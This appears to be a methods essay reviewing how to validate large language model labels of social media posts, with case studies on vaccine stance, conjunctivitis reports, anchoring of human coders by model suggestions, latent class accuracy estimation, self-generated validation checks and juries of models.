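Subject experts are the usual first choice as coders, but they do not always agree with each other more than laypeople do. In *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics*, Deiner, Deiner and colleagues (2025) had two ophthalmologists and two people with no medical training label the same 90 posts about outbreaks of conjunctivitis (pink eye). The lay coders had long experience with social media. All four attended practice sessions and then worked without seeing each other's labels or the model's.

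The lay coders agreed more among themselves on whether a post described an infectious outbreak, with a kappa of 0.58 against 0.25 for the ophthalmologists. The ophthalmologists agreed more on severity, with an intraclass correlation (an agreement measure for ordered or numerical ratings, on which 1 is perfect) of 0.38 against 0.18. With 90 posts, the confidence intervals are wide and overlap on both questions. The ophthalmologists' kappa may be low because they saw more possible causes for the same symptoms. Practice sessions evidently did not guarantee agreement in either group.

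The choice of coder therefore has to depend on the concept being coded. Judging how dangerous an eye infection sounds takes clinical knowledge. Deiner and colleagues recruited the lay coders because spotting that a post about pink eye is a joke takes familiarity with the platform.

Experts are also hard to get. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared experts, students, crowdworkers and a language model on labelling the sentiment that texts express about particular aspects of their subject. The expert labels were the best, but a single expert produced them, so the study could not measure how much experts agree.

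Two coders can reveal a disagreement but cannot settle it by vote. Rashid and colleagues brought in a third coder only for the disputed posts, which saved 124 judgements. However, nobody rechecked the 124 posts where the first two coders agreed, and with chance agreement at 0.375, some of those matches were probably luck. Even a third coder does not guarantee a majority when there are three possible labels.

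Xia and colleagues settled disagreements by discussion and called on a third researcher when that failed. Discussion can reveal a missing coding rule, but the more senior coder may simply prevail, and the final label does not show that the coders disagreed. Both teams calculated agreement before adjudication, which resolves all disagreements.

### Which texts go into the sample

Xia and colleagues used two separate samples of 200 reviews. Coders labelled the first before the model started, to find out whether people could apply the manual consistently. After GPT-5.4 Thinking had labelled the whole collection, the team drew the second sample and compared the model's labels with adjudicated human labels. The two matched on 87% of reviews for the main aspect of care and 85% for tone.

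Using separate samples lets a team discover an unworkable manual before paying for a full run, and keeps the texts used to repair the manual out of the final test. The second sample also came from every part of the model's processing order, so it could reveal a problem in one stretch of the run. The drawback is that the kappa of 0.84 describes the first sample, while the model's score depends on the labels in the second. It is unclear from the methods section whether the people labelling the second sample could see the model's answers.

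Choosing a validation sample by the model's own labels can overstate how well the model agrees with human coders. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI-generated scenarios about policy risks, had two raters and a model sort 200 written answers into two classes. Half of the answers were picked by the label the model gave them and half at random. Agreement was lower on the random half, where kappa was 0.80 between the two raters, 0.71 between the model and the rater who had turned the codebook into the prompt, and 0.66 between the model and the other rater. The intervals are too wide to make much of the gap between the model's two scores, but the prompt may well reflect its writer's assumptions that aren't in the codebook, so the other rater is the more useful check.

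### From posts to comments

Comments made up 96% of the texts that Rashid and colleagues collected, but no person labelled their tone because a comment often makes sense only alongside the post it answers. In an exploratory exercise, the researchers had GPT-OSS label all 15,019 comments, and it classified 40% of them as positive.

To see how much the labels depended on the model, the researchers ran both Gemini and GPT-OSS on the same texts. The two models agreed on 92.3% of the 400 unlabelled posts, with a kappa of 0.797. On a sample of 1,500 comments, they agreed on 46.3%, with a kappa of 0.102, compared with the roughly 40% agreement expected by chance.

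A second model's labels cannot replace human labels. The two models disagreed on more than half of the comments, and at least one of them was wrong each time, but comparing them does not reveal which one. They agreed on 92.3% of the 400 posts, although each matched the experts on only about 65% of the test posts. If Gemini was wrong equally often on the 400 posts, then both models gave the same wrong label to at least 27% of them.

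Gemini labelled 13% of the posts positive, while a different model labelled 40% of the comments positive. Because both the model and the type of text differ, the gap may not mean that replies are more cheerful than the posts they answer, although that would be plausible on a support forum. Rashid and colleagues warn against reading the gap as a real difference.

The conjunctivitis study did have human labels for several kinds of text, and its results show how much performance can drop from one kind to another. Deiner and colleagues refined their prompt on artificial posts that a program had assembled from stock phrases. Judged against the ophthalmologists, GPT-4 identified the cause of an outbreak with an average sensitivity of 0.63 on artificial posts, 0.47 on forum posts and 0.10 on tweets. The exact figures matter little now, because the study used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and only 26 forum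 posts and 26 tweets. Still, a team that had tested the model only on the artificial posts would have missed its low sensitivity on tweets.

The remedy for the Reddit study would be to have coders label a random sample of comments, reading each one with the thread above it. A sample of 200 comments would roughly double the original coding work.

### Coders who see the model's label first

Fang and colleagues list correcting a model's labels among the ways to build a reference set. A strong model, preferably a different one from the model under test, drafts the labels and people verify them. This looks quicker than labelling from scratch, but recent experiments suggest that the verifiers mostly accept the model's labels.

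Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran the most direct test, with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to label 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccine decisions, using 20 labels. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw only the quote. Others also saw GPT-4's labels, presented as plain suggestions, as suggestions from AI, or as options already highlighted.

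Without GPT-4's suggestions, the crowd's labels included 40% of those GPT-4 had given. With them, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. GPT-4's average weighted F1 was 0.47 when scored against the unaided crowd's labels and 0.79 when scored against labels from the crowd that had seen its answers.

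The findings about vaccination also changed. Unaided coders found 4 quotes in which someone had based the decision on data, making this the rarest personal motive. Coders who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found 19. The suggestions did not save time. Workers took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

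The suggestions may have made the labels better. Unaided crowdworkers agreed only poorly to moderately on this task, and the experiment had no expert labels to show whether the aided or unaided labels were more accurate. Experts might also resist suggestions more than crowdworkers do. Either way, a score of 0.79 cannot count as an independent check, because the model's suggestions influenced the labels it was scored against. All five coders chose the same label for 8% of GPT-4's suggestions when they worked unaided and for 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted, so a reference set anchored in this way also looks more reliable than it is.

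*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects when the same people labelled social media comments about housing costs, first unaided and then by correcting a model's labels. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the mix of labels changed. The model's own labels did not shift in the same way, so the comments are less likely to have caused the change. Practice could still account for some of it, since the assisted round came second.

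Planting errors gives a cleaner test of whether people catch a model's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people greenhouse gas emission figures, supposedly extracted by AI from company reports, and asked whether each was correct. Participants caught 82% of the planted errors that were misspelled or garbled numbers and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught just 31% of the errors that people could recognize only by applying the task's definitions, which are the kind a codebook is meant to prevent.

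There were only ten tables, so each of these percentages comes from very few examples. No group worked without AI suggestions, so people may have missed some errors because the rules were hard, not because they deferred to the AI. Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors. A bonus for accuracy made no difference. People made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value, although their overall accuracy was no worse.

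Not every study finds that AI suggestions pull annotators' labels towards the model's. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* reports a pilot in which 18 people marked and labelled video segments. Suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made the annotators more consistent, but their labels stayed about as close to a human consensus as before. The suggestions seem mainly to have standardized where people placed the start and end of each segment, which is a narrower decision than interpreting a quote about vaccines.

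Using a different model to draft the labels, as Fang and colleagues prefer, should reduce the problem but not remove it. In the vaccine experiment, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, while each model scored below 0.50 against the unaided crowd, so drafts from one model would have pulled the coders somewhat towards the other model's labels.

Blind coding can be discouraging because it tends to expose disagreement that the model's labels would have hidden. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments, and agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then tried blind labeling, but went back to showing the model's answers for the remaining 160 fragments. A team that can't label everything blind can still do so for a random part of the sample. If the model scores much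 higher on the texts where coders saw its labels, the difference measures how much those labels influenced them.

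## Tweets on vaccination: accuracy class by class

Negative posts were common in the pregnancy study, but they can be much rarer among tweets about vaccination, where they are the class health agencies most want to count. In *Use of large language models as a scalable approach*, Espinosa and Salathé (2024) compared several ways of labelling 1,000 random English-language tweets about vaccines, posted between December 2019 and March 2022, as negative, neutral or positive towards vaccination.

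Four experts each independently labelled all 1,000 tweets: Espinosa and Salathé themselves, plus an experienced annotator and an administrator from their lab at EPFL, a Swiss university. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, 467 crowd workers labelled the same tweets for four cents each, with at least three workers per tweet. The six language models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each ran with eight different prompts, for 48 combinations. Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so their scores are out of date, but the study's measurement problems still come up.

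### Stance and sentiment

Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text, while stance is the writer's position on a particular question. Espinosa and Salathé give the example "I am angry that I haven't been vaccinated yet", which has a negative sentiment and a positive stance. An agency that counted negative sentiment as opposition would wrongly classify this person as opposed to vaccination.

They also ran VADER, an older program that scores a text from −1 to +1 using a list of emotional words and some rules. VADER measures only sentiment, but it matched the experts' stance labels more often than most of the Llama 3 8B prompts did, and more often than some prompts for four of the other models. This was largely because it labelled most tweets neutral, which was usually correct.

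Prompt wording strongly affected the weaker models' labels. The first two prompts contained no examples and asked for the "sentiment" regarding vaccination. They differed mainly in that the second also asked for an explanation. GPT-3.5 labelled most tweets positive with the first prompt and most negative with the second. Only the eighth prompt explained the difference between general sentiment and stance.

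### Most methods scored below the baseline

The main reference set consists of the 756 tweets on which at least three of the four experts agreed. Of these, 74.1% were neutral, 19.4% positive and 6.5% negative. A program that labels every tweet neutral would therefore have an accuracy of 0.741, which is the majority-class baseline. Only seven of the 48 combinations beat it, all using GPT-4. The other 41, the crowd workers and VADER did worse.

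A method less accurate than the baseline can still be worth using, because the baseline labels every tweet neutral and so finds no negative ones. The baseline's macro F1 is only 0.28.

The crowd workers had a sensitivity of 0.08 for negative tweets. About 49 of the 756 tweets (6.5%) were negative, and the workers found about four of them. Their specificity for the class was 0.99, so they rarely labelled other tweets negative. They were told to choose "neutral" for news, factual statements and anything ambiguous, and had no separate label for unclear tweets. Espinosa and Salathé suspect that this is why the workers labelled so few tweets negative.

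Scores for each class also let readers estimate how accurately a model would label a different mix of tweets. Kim, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments*, tested three models from 2024 on posts about the HPV vaccine and heated tobacco. They deliberately used equal numbers of supporting and opposing messages, and later added a smaller set of neutral ones. The first three columns below give the share of HPV tweets in each class that the models labelled correctly. The last two are calculated from those shares, the final one using the mix of stances in Espinosa and Salathé's 756 tweets.

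| | Anti-vaccine | Pro-vaccine | Neutral | Average of anti and pro | Accuracy if 74.1% are neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Always "neutral" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.74 |

Llama 3 seldom answers "neutral", so it is the best of the three models on tweets that take a side and the worst on the realistic mix. The calculation is only illustrative because the two teams studied different vaccines and may have defined "neutral" differently. A balanced sample suited Kim and colleagues because they were measuring the models, not estimating opinion. A researcher choosing a model for a real collection would also need each model's accuracy on neutral tweets.

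### Forty-nine negative tweets

If a model finds 80% of the 49 negative tweets, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 0.67 to 0.89, so it might miss anywhere from one negative tweet in nine to one in three. All four experts agreed on about 280 tweets, of which 5.0%, or 14, were negative. For those 14, the interval at the same sensitivity is wider, from 0.54 to 0.93.

To narrow the interval to five points either side, a team would need about 250 negative tweets. At the rates in this study, that means labelling about 5,000 tweets, with four experts labelling each one.

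Some researchers instead choose the size of the human-coded sample as a share of the dataset. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers harmful posts about US elections, cites simulations suggesting that hand-coding about 1% of a dataset is enough if coders agree well. That rule can't be right for rare classes in general, because the number of examples it yields depends on the size of the dataset. If 6.5% of texts are in the class, a 1% sample contains about 65 of them in a dataset of 100,000 posts, but only six or seven in a dataset of 10,000.

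A less laborious remedy is to search for the rare class deliberately. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of how Reddit users respond to misinformation, aimed for 100 comments for each of three stances on each of three topics. GPT-4o picked likely candidates from 65,173 comments, and two annotators then labelled 900. This gives plenty of examples per class but, like other samples picked with a model's help, probably overstates the models' accuracy, because comments that GPT-4o could not recognise as belonging to a class had little chance of being picked. Also labelling a random sample of the comments GPT-4o passed over would help estimate how many it had missed.

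### Whose idea of neutral

The 6.5% figure depends on who labelled the tweets. The four experts classed 87.2%, 79.6%, 45.8% and 36.4% of the tweets as neutral. The first and third figures are from the two public health experts, who wrote the study.

The expert who labelled the most tweets neutral and the one who labelled the fewest must have disagreed on at least 50.8% of tweets, the difference between their shares of neutral labels. If one of them were the reference, the other's accuracy could not exceed 0.49. A program that always answers "neutral" would score 0.87 against the first and 0.36 against the second, so whether a model beats this baseline depends heavily on which expert is the reference. When Espinosa and Salathé scored the models against each expert separately, some prompts differed significantly from the all-neutral baseline for only two of the four experts.

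The crowd workers had a written rule for "neutral", but the study describes none for the experts, who were asked to judge the tweet author's stance from the text alone. A tweet announcing that a clinic has vaccines available could be neutral information or mild support, so a codebook would need a rule for such cases. The experts' labels seem to differ because each expert resolved these ambiguities differently across hundreds of tweets.

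### The disputed quarter

Most of the scores exclude the 243 tweets on which fewer than three of the four experts agreed. The experts split two against two on 214 of these, and 73.8% of the splits were between neutral and positive. Because there were only three labels, the other 56 or so splits must each have included two votes for negative. Another 10 tweets had two votes for negative and one for each of the other labels. Espinosa and Salathé therefore set aside about 66 tweets that half the experts had labelled negative, more than the 49 negative tweets they kept.

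The sensitivity figures for the negative class therefore describe only its clearer cases. The same can happen in other collections. In a pilot for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, annotators agreed unanimously on 63% of the 156 comments that the majority labeled not anti-immigrant, but on only 30% of the 44 it labeled anti-immigrant. Keeping only the unanimous comments would cut the anti-immigrant share from 22% to about 12%.

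Espinosa and Salathé scored the tied tweets separately, picking one of the experts' two labels at random as the reference. Accuracy ranged from 0.22 to 0.52. A model that always gave one of those two labels would score only about 0.50 on average, so 0.52 is about as good as a model could do.

A model with an accuracy of 0.80 on the agreed tweets and 0.52 on the tied ones has an accuracy of 0.74 on all 970. The 0.80 overstates the model's performance, as in the pregnancy study, but the 0.74 understates it, because two experts also chose many of the labels counted as errors. Instead of adjudicating the ties, researchers could report the accuracy on agreed tweets alongside the share of tied tweets on which the model gave either of the experts' labels.

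### Tweets reused in the prompts

To build prompts 4 to 7, Espinosa and Salathé ran a prompt on a random sample of 100 tweets, then added tweets that the model had mislabelled to the next prompt as examples with the correct label. They listed tweets that the model had wrongly labelled neutral as exceptions to the neutral class. Prompt 7 contained ten positive examples, seven negative, two neutral and six exceptions.

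This is a sensible way to improve a prompt, but those 100 tweets can no longer be part of the held-out set, because the new prompt may fix those mistakes without helping on new texts. Espinosa and Salathé do not mention removing them before scoring.

Reusing test tweets as prompt examples could inflate accuracy most for negative tweets, the rarest class. A random 100 of the 1,000 tweets should include about five of the 49 agreed negative ones, and prompt 7 has five more negative examples than prompt 3, the last prompt written before the error-fixing began. If those are the same five tweets, the prompt contains the answers for a tenth of the class, and a model that really finds 60% of negative tweets would score 64%. The reuse also makes the comparison with crowd workers less fair, since the workers saw only two examples per class.

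It cannot explain the main result, though, because GPT-4 also beat the baseline with prompts 2 and 3. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did best with prompts that contained no examples, which Espinosa and Salathé attribute to overfitting, where models stick too closely to the examples in the prompt.

Fang and colleagues' three-way split, described earlier, is now the usual recommendation. In *MoPrO-SD*, Sabbaghan, Gyawali and colleagues (2026) applied it to an automated version of the same error-fixing. They had three people label each of 2,000 vaccine tweets (Fleiss' kappa 0.778) and divided the tweets into 500 for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing. A language model rewrote the definitions of "favor", "against" and "neutral" one at a time, after reviewing the training tweets of that class that the current prompt got wrong. The researchers scored the whole prompt on the validation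 tweets after each of ten rounds, then ran the best-scoring version on the test tweets.

On some runs the validation score dropped sharply and then recovered, so the best score from ten rounds is partly due to luck, but the gains held up in the separate test. Macro F1 rose from 0.56 with the hand-written prompt to 0.69 for Mistral Small 3.2, an open model from 2025, and from 0.38 to 0.66 for Google's Gemma 3.

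The test set contains 259 "against" tweets, enough to narrow an estimated sensitivity of 0.80 to a range of 0.75 to 0.84. But Sabbaghan and colleagues published only macro F1, so readers cannot tell which classes improved, which can matter a good deal. For example, *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026) traced its method's gains on one unbalanced dataset to a tendency to change predictions to neutral. On more balanced datasets, the method did no better than plain prompts.

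### What newer models get right

Gyawali, Caragea and colleagues (2025), in *The shifting landscape of vaccine discourse*, published scores for each class. They labelled 500 vaccine posts from X by hand and ran Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, on them five times. These are the averages:

| Human label | Posts | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 141 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
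| Favor | 192 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Neutral | 167 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

Overall accuracy was 0.66. Gyawali and colleagues compare this with 0.33 for random guessing. The model also beats the fairer baseline of 0.38, which comes from always predicting the most common class.

Llama 3.3 misses very few posts that oppose vaccines, an improvement on the weaker methods of 2024. But it achieves this by using the "against" label too often, on roughly 240 of the 500 posts when human coders had used it on 141. It also put more than three-quarters of the neutral posts into other classes. On Espinosa and Salathé's mix of tweets, the same sensitivities would give an accuracy of 0.40. Gyawali and colleagues used the model's labels on 240,000 posts to chart monthly opinion, but warned that the chart shows directions, not precise shares.

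Tone still caused mistakes. One person complained, ending in capital letters, that the age of eligibility for the vaccine kept going up. The human label was "in favor", since the writer evidently wanted the vaccine, but the model labeled the tweet "against". This is almost the same case as Espinosa and Salathé's angry sentence.

GPT-4o, another 2024 model, made the opposite kind of error in a study of what happened after X dropped its COVID-19 misinformation policy. In *Auditing the impact of social media's policy shift on anti-vaccine discourse*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their prompt on 1,977 expert-labelled tweets from an outside benchmark and found a precision of 0.951 and a sensitivity of 0.824 for the anti-vaccine class. They report scores only for that class, and the precision applies only to the benchmark's mix of stances. If half of the benchmark's tweets were anti-vaccine,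 for instance, the model's precision would fall to about 0.57 in a collection where 6.5% were.

Models from 2026 do better on stance, at least outside health. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with no examples in the prompt. All three reached kappas between 0.66 and 0.78 against the reference on sentiment and on stance towards each country, whereas the two human coders' kappas with each other on stance were 0.52 and 0.56. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the same three models had voted on the items the coders disputed.

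Rare classes remain hard to label even when test scores are high. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) covers cancer misinformation on Reddit, a different label from stance but similarly rare. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-5.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash had weighted F1 scores between 0.885 and 0.888, but GPT-5.5 found 91% of the misinformation posts in the test set while the other two found 97%. The researchers chose GPT-4o and Gemini for the full collection of about 134,000 posts, partly because of cost, and used prompts that had raised the share found to 98% for both models.

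GPT-4o then flagged 2,933 posts and Gemini flagged 3,680, but only 1,730 posts were in both sets. If each model found 98% of the misinformation in the collection, both would have flagged at least 96% of it, so the collection could contain at most about 1,800 misinformation posts. More than a third of GPT-4o's flags and half of Gemini's would then be false alarms. The researchers kept only the posts that both models flagged. This removes many of the false alarms but, as with the Reddit posts on pregnancy weight, not the mistakes that the two models share.

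## Canadian COVID-19 tweets: measuring accuracy when no coder is assumed correct

In the vaccination study, a model's score depended heavily on which of the four experts served as the reference. Denis-Robichaud, Carabin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach for assessing the accuracy*, assumed that every coder, human or machine, makes mistakes, and estimated all the error rates together without using any coder as the reference.

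The method comes from medicine. When no test for a disease is fully reliable, epidemiologists give the same people several tests and use the pattern of results to infer how accurate each test is and how common the disease is. A person's true status is called the "latent class" because nobody observes it. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a range of plausible values for each unknown, and revises it using the data.

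Denis-Robichaud and colleagues analysed English-language tweets from Canada about COVID-19, 443 for topic (vaccination, mask-wearing or social distancing) and 801 for sentiment (whether the author supported public health measures, opposed them or was neutral). Five crowd workers labelled every tweet without seeing any program's answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, labelled both sets. A keyword filter labelled the topics, and an older neural network, trained on general tweets from 2016 and 2017, labelled the sentiment. Each tweet therefore had seven labels. The crowd workers agreed closely on topics, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.81 and 0.91, but only moderately on sentiment, at 0.44.

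### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Suppose two coders flag tweets that oppose a health measure. If their errors are unrelated, the share of tweets that both of them flag is

share both flag = p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

where p is the true share opposed, Se is a coder's sensitivity and Sp is a coder's specificity. Similar formulas give the share for every other combination of labels. The analysis searches for the values of p, Se and Sp that best reproduce the combinations in the data. A coder who often flags the same tweets as the others comes out as accurate, because under this assumption the truth is the only thing that makes coders agree beyond chance.

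Researchers need at least as many independent numbers from the coders' labels as there are unknowns, as Lewis and Torgerson (2012) explain in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. One coder supplies one number, the share flagged, but there are three unknowns, the true share and the coder's two error rates. Three coders supply seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. Two coders are enough if they label two populations, because each population supplies three numbers and there are six unknowns, two true shares and four error rates. This works only if the true shares differ. When they are similar, the second population adds little information and the estimates can be very poor.

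Denis-Robichaud and colleagues chose their two periods for this reason. From December 2020 to February 2021, Canada was at the peak of its second wave and most adults could not yet get a vaccine. From June to August 2021, cases were few and every adult could get one. The analysis assumes that each coder's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both periods, a strong assumption when the language of the pandemic was changing. With seven coders, one period would have provided enough data for the estimates, and pooling the two gave similar estimates for sentiment.

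### What the estimates mean for a count of opposition

In identifying topics, GPT-4o-mini clearly beat the keyword filter only on vaccination, with a sensitivity of 0.88 against 0.80. For tweets opposing health measures, its sensitivity was 0.63 and its specificity 0.84. The five crowd workers had sensitivities of 0.54 to 0.61 and specificities of 0.94 to 1.00. The model found slightly more of the opposing tweets than the workers did, but it wrongly labelled many more other tweets as opposing.

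The table shows how these error rates would affect a plug-in estimate. For crowd workers, one end of each range combines the lowest sensitivity with the highest specificity, and the other end combines the highest sensitivity with the lowest specificity.

| True share opposed | GPT-4o-mini reports | One crowd worker reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3–9% |
| 10% | 21% | 5–12% |
| 30% | 30% | 16–23% |
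| 50% | 40% | 27–34% |

Like the model in the health agency example, GPT-4o-mini overestimates opposition when it is rare and underestimates how much it changes. Its errors cancel out when the true share of opposition is around 30%.

Crowd workers' estimates of opposition are closer to the truth when it is rare and far too low when it is common. Any correction that relies on a human-coded sample, such as the one researchers applied to political tweets in Germany, carries over whatever the human coders miss.

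### Checking the estimates against the labels

The estimates for opposition do not fit the labels they came from. The older neural network flagged 58 of the 801 tweets as opposed, which is about how many it would flag by mistake (56) if no tweets were opposed, given its estimated specificity of 0.93. Yet its published accuracy and precision imply that about 30% of the tweets were opposed, and at that share it should have flagged about 140. GPT-4o-mini flagged 195 tweets, against about 240 expected.

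Denis-Robichaud and colleagues analysed support, opposition and neutrality separately, and the published figures imply true shares of about 42%, 30% and 45%. These shares are also inconsistent with each other, because they total 117% and each tweet should have at most one sentiment.

The mask-wearing result is also hard to believe. The crowd workers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.89, but each is estimated to have missed roughly 30% of the tweets about masks. If they had missed different tweets, their kappa would have been about 0.5. The estimates make sense only if all five missed nearly the same tweets, and GPT-4o-mini and the keyword filter apparently missed most of them too. Such tweets may exist, but the labels contain almost no evidence of them.

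A likely source of trouble is the part of the analysis that allows for related errors. Two coders are conditionally dependent if, among tweets with the same true label, one coder's mistake makes the other's more likely. Sarcasm that fools one reader will often fool another. The analysis handles this by adding a term to the formula for each pair of coders:

share of opposed tweets that both flag = Se₁ × Se₂ + covariance

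Seven coders make 21 pairs, and with two true classes and two periods that comes to 84 covariance terms. The whole analysis has 108 unknowns. In principle, there are 254 independent numbers to estimate them from, but these are counts spread over 256 possible combinations of labels and period. With 443 or 801 tweets, many of those combinations are empty or nearly so. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, warn that including every possible pair may leave the data unable to determine the answer, and that the limits needed to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1 can change the priors substantially.

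Leaving out the covariances is also risky. In an example from Lewis and Torgerson, where 200 subjects each take three tests, the estimated prevalence is 18.3% if the tests' errors are assumed to be unrelated and 36.2% if the errors of two tests are allowed to be related among diseased subjects.

The analysis also relies on priors to distinguish a group of good coders from a group that gets everything backwards, since swapping the two classes produces the same combinations of labels. Denis-Robichaud and colleagues rule out the second case by assuming that a typical coder's sensitivity and specificity are above 0.5. They also tried flat priors, which gave similar estimates except for mask-wearing, where the computation did not converge.

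### When coders share a misreading

If all five crowd workers missed the sarcasm in "So grateful to the government for closing my gym again" and read it as support, the latent class would shift towards tweets that look opposed to a casual reader. A model that recognised the sarcasm would then be counted as raising a false alarm. Some of GPT-4o-mini's apparent false alarms may therefore be correct.

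Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, show that several tests with correlated errors can make a better test look less accurate than it is. They simulated 500 people taking five tests. Four were similar blood tests whose errors were correlated among infected people. The fifth worked differently and had a specificity of 0.99, meaning it correctly classified 99% of uninfected people. When the analysis ignored the correlation between the four blood tests, it underestimated the fifth test's specificity, and the 95% interval contained the true value in only 8% of simulations. When the analysis accounted for the correlation, the interval contained the true value in 97% of simulations.

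Keddie and colleagues still found that ignoring the link was much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect. There is also some evidence that the method can recover real error rates. Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, applied it to classifiers of breast tumours with known diagnoses. For one classifier, the estimated error rates were within 0.03 and 0.002 of the true ones. But Lewis and Torgerson describe another case, with 666 observations and three tests, in which the method estimated prevalence at 42% and a trusted test estimated it at 54%.

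Only outside information can distinguish an error that annotators share from a correct label. Adding a sixth crowd worker would not help much, because that person is likely to misread the same tweets. Asking some of the people who wrote the tweets what they meant would help more, since their answers would not depend on how strangers read the text.

### Rebuilding a text from its label

Hansen's Federal Reserve working paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (2026) proposes a check that needs no human labels. A model labels a passage, say as negative, and then writes many new passages from that label, with instructions about topic, length and style. Software scores how close in meaning the original is to the new passages. The label passes if the original resembles the new passages about as closely as another passage written from the same label would.

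Hansen adds two requirements to answer the objection that the method is circular because the model checks its own work. First, when the model labels the new passages it wrote, its label must match the one it wrote them from at least 90% of the time. Second, passages written from different labels must be distinguishable, which Hansen calls separation. A model that wrote positive text whatever label it received should fail this second requirement. Hansen concedes that the checks would miss only a model that mislabels in both directions and also writes in both directions with exactly the opposite bias, which she considers highly unlikely.

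The separation test is too weak to support this reply. As Hansen describes it, the researcher compares passages written from two labels and sets the pass mark by repeating the same comparison with new passages, so two sets of identical passages would pass about 95% of the time. All 55 separation tests on her five example texts passed. In one, passages written as "mostly negative" were closer to passages written as "negative" (0.639) than the original text was (0.620), but the labels still counted as separate.

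There is also a more ordinary error that the reply doesn't cover. A model that treats objecting to a mandate as opposing the vaccine will do so both when it labels and when it writes, so it will pass. The check measures whether the model applies a concept consistently, but the model's version of the concept may differ from the researcher's.

Hansen also ran the check on financial news sentences that people had already labelled, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 model. Among sentences the model labelled positive, the label passed in 31 of 50 cases (62%) where people had also said positive and 16 of 31 (52%) where they had said neutral. Hansen suggests that in the second group the model may have caught an economic meaning that people missed. That is plausible for some of them, but a check that can barely tell right labels from wrong ones would also produce pass rates like these.

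It does catch some mistakes. It rejected the label when the model wrongly identified investments as a topic in a bank's annual report, and it rejected a sentiment label for a sarcastic Reddit thread. It can't be used where a model refuses to write the text, as with hate speech, and that could rule out much of what health agencies want to monitor.

### A jury of models

Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, used several models to set the reference labels for ContentBench, a public test of how well cheap models code short texts. The texts are 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research, in five categories such as genuine praise and sarcastic critique. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, then they and Claude Opus 4.1 labelled them independently. Haman kept a post only if all three models agreed, and he checked every final label himself. The best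 cheap models matched the three models' labels on more than 99% of posts.

This is circular in a different way, since two of the three jurors also wrote the posts. Haman replies that no single model can determine a label, because the other two must agree, and that his own review guards against obvious mistakes. He describes the scores as agreement with a documented procedure, not as proof that models equal trained human coders. The unanimity rule also removes the ambiguous posts that caused most of the problems in the Reddit and vaccination studies.

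Unanimity is reassuring only if the jurors make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared them with the majority of 100 human annotators per item. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Kohli converts the overlap in errors into a number of independent votes:

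effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With φ at 0.391, nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and three are equivalent to 1.7. Errors were almost as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company, and the most closely correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model.

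Kohli's items included many on which people disagree, so ContentBench's error rate is probably well below 9.1%. His results are more worrying for latent class analysis run on models alone. On his main dataset, the Dawid-Skene method, which is an older method related to the Canadian analysis and assumes that errors are unrelated, did slightly worse than a majority vote (70.7% against 72.0%).

Haman's review is the only human check on the jury, and he saw each label as he judged it. The experiments on vaccine quotes suggest that people who are shown a label tend to accept it. Having someone label 200 random posts without seeing the existing labels would be an easy improvement.

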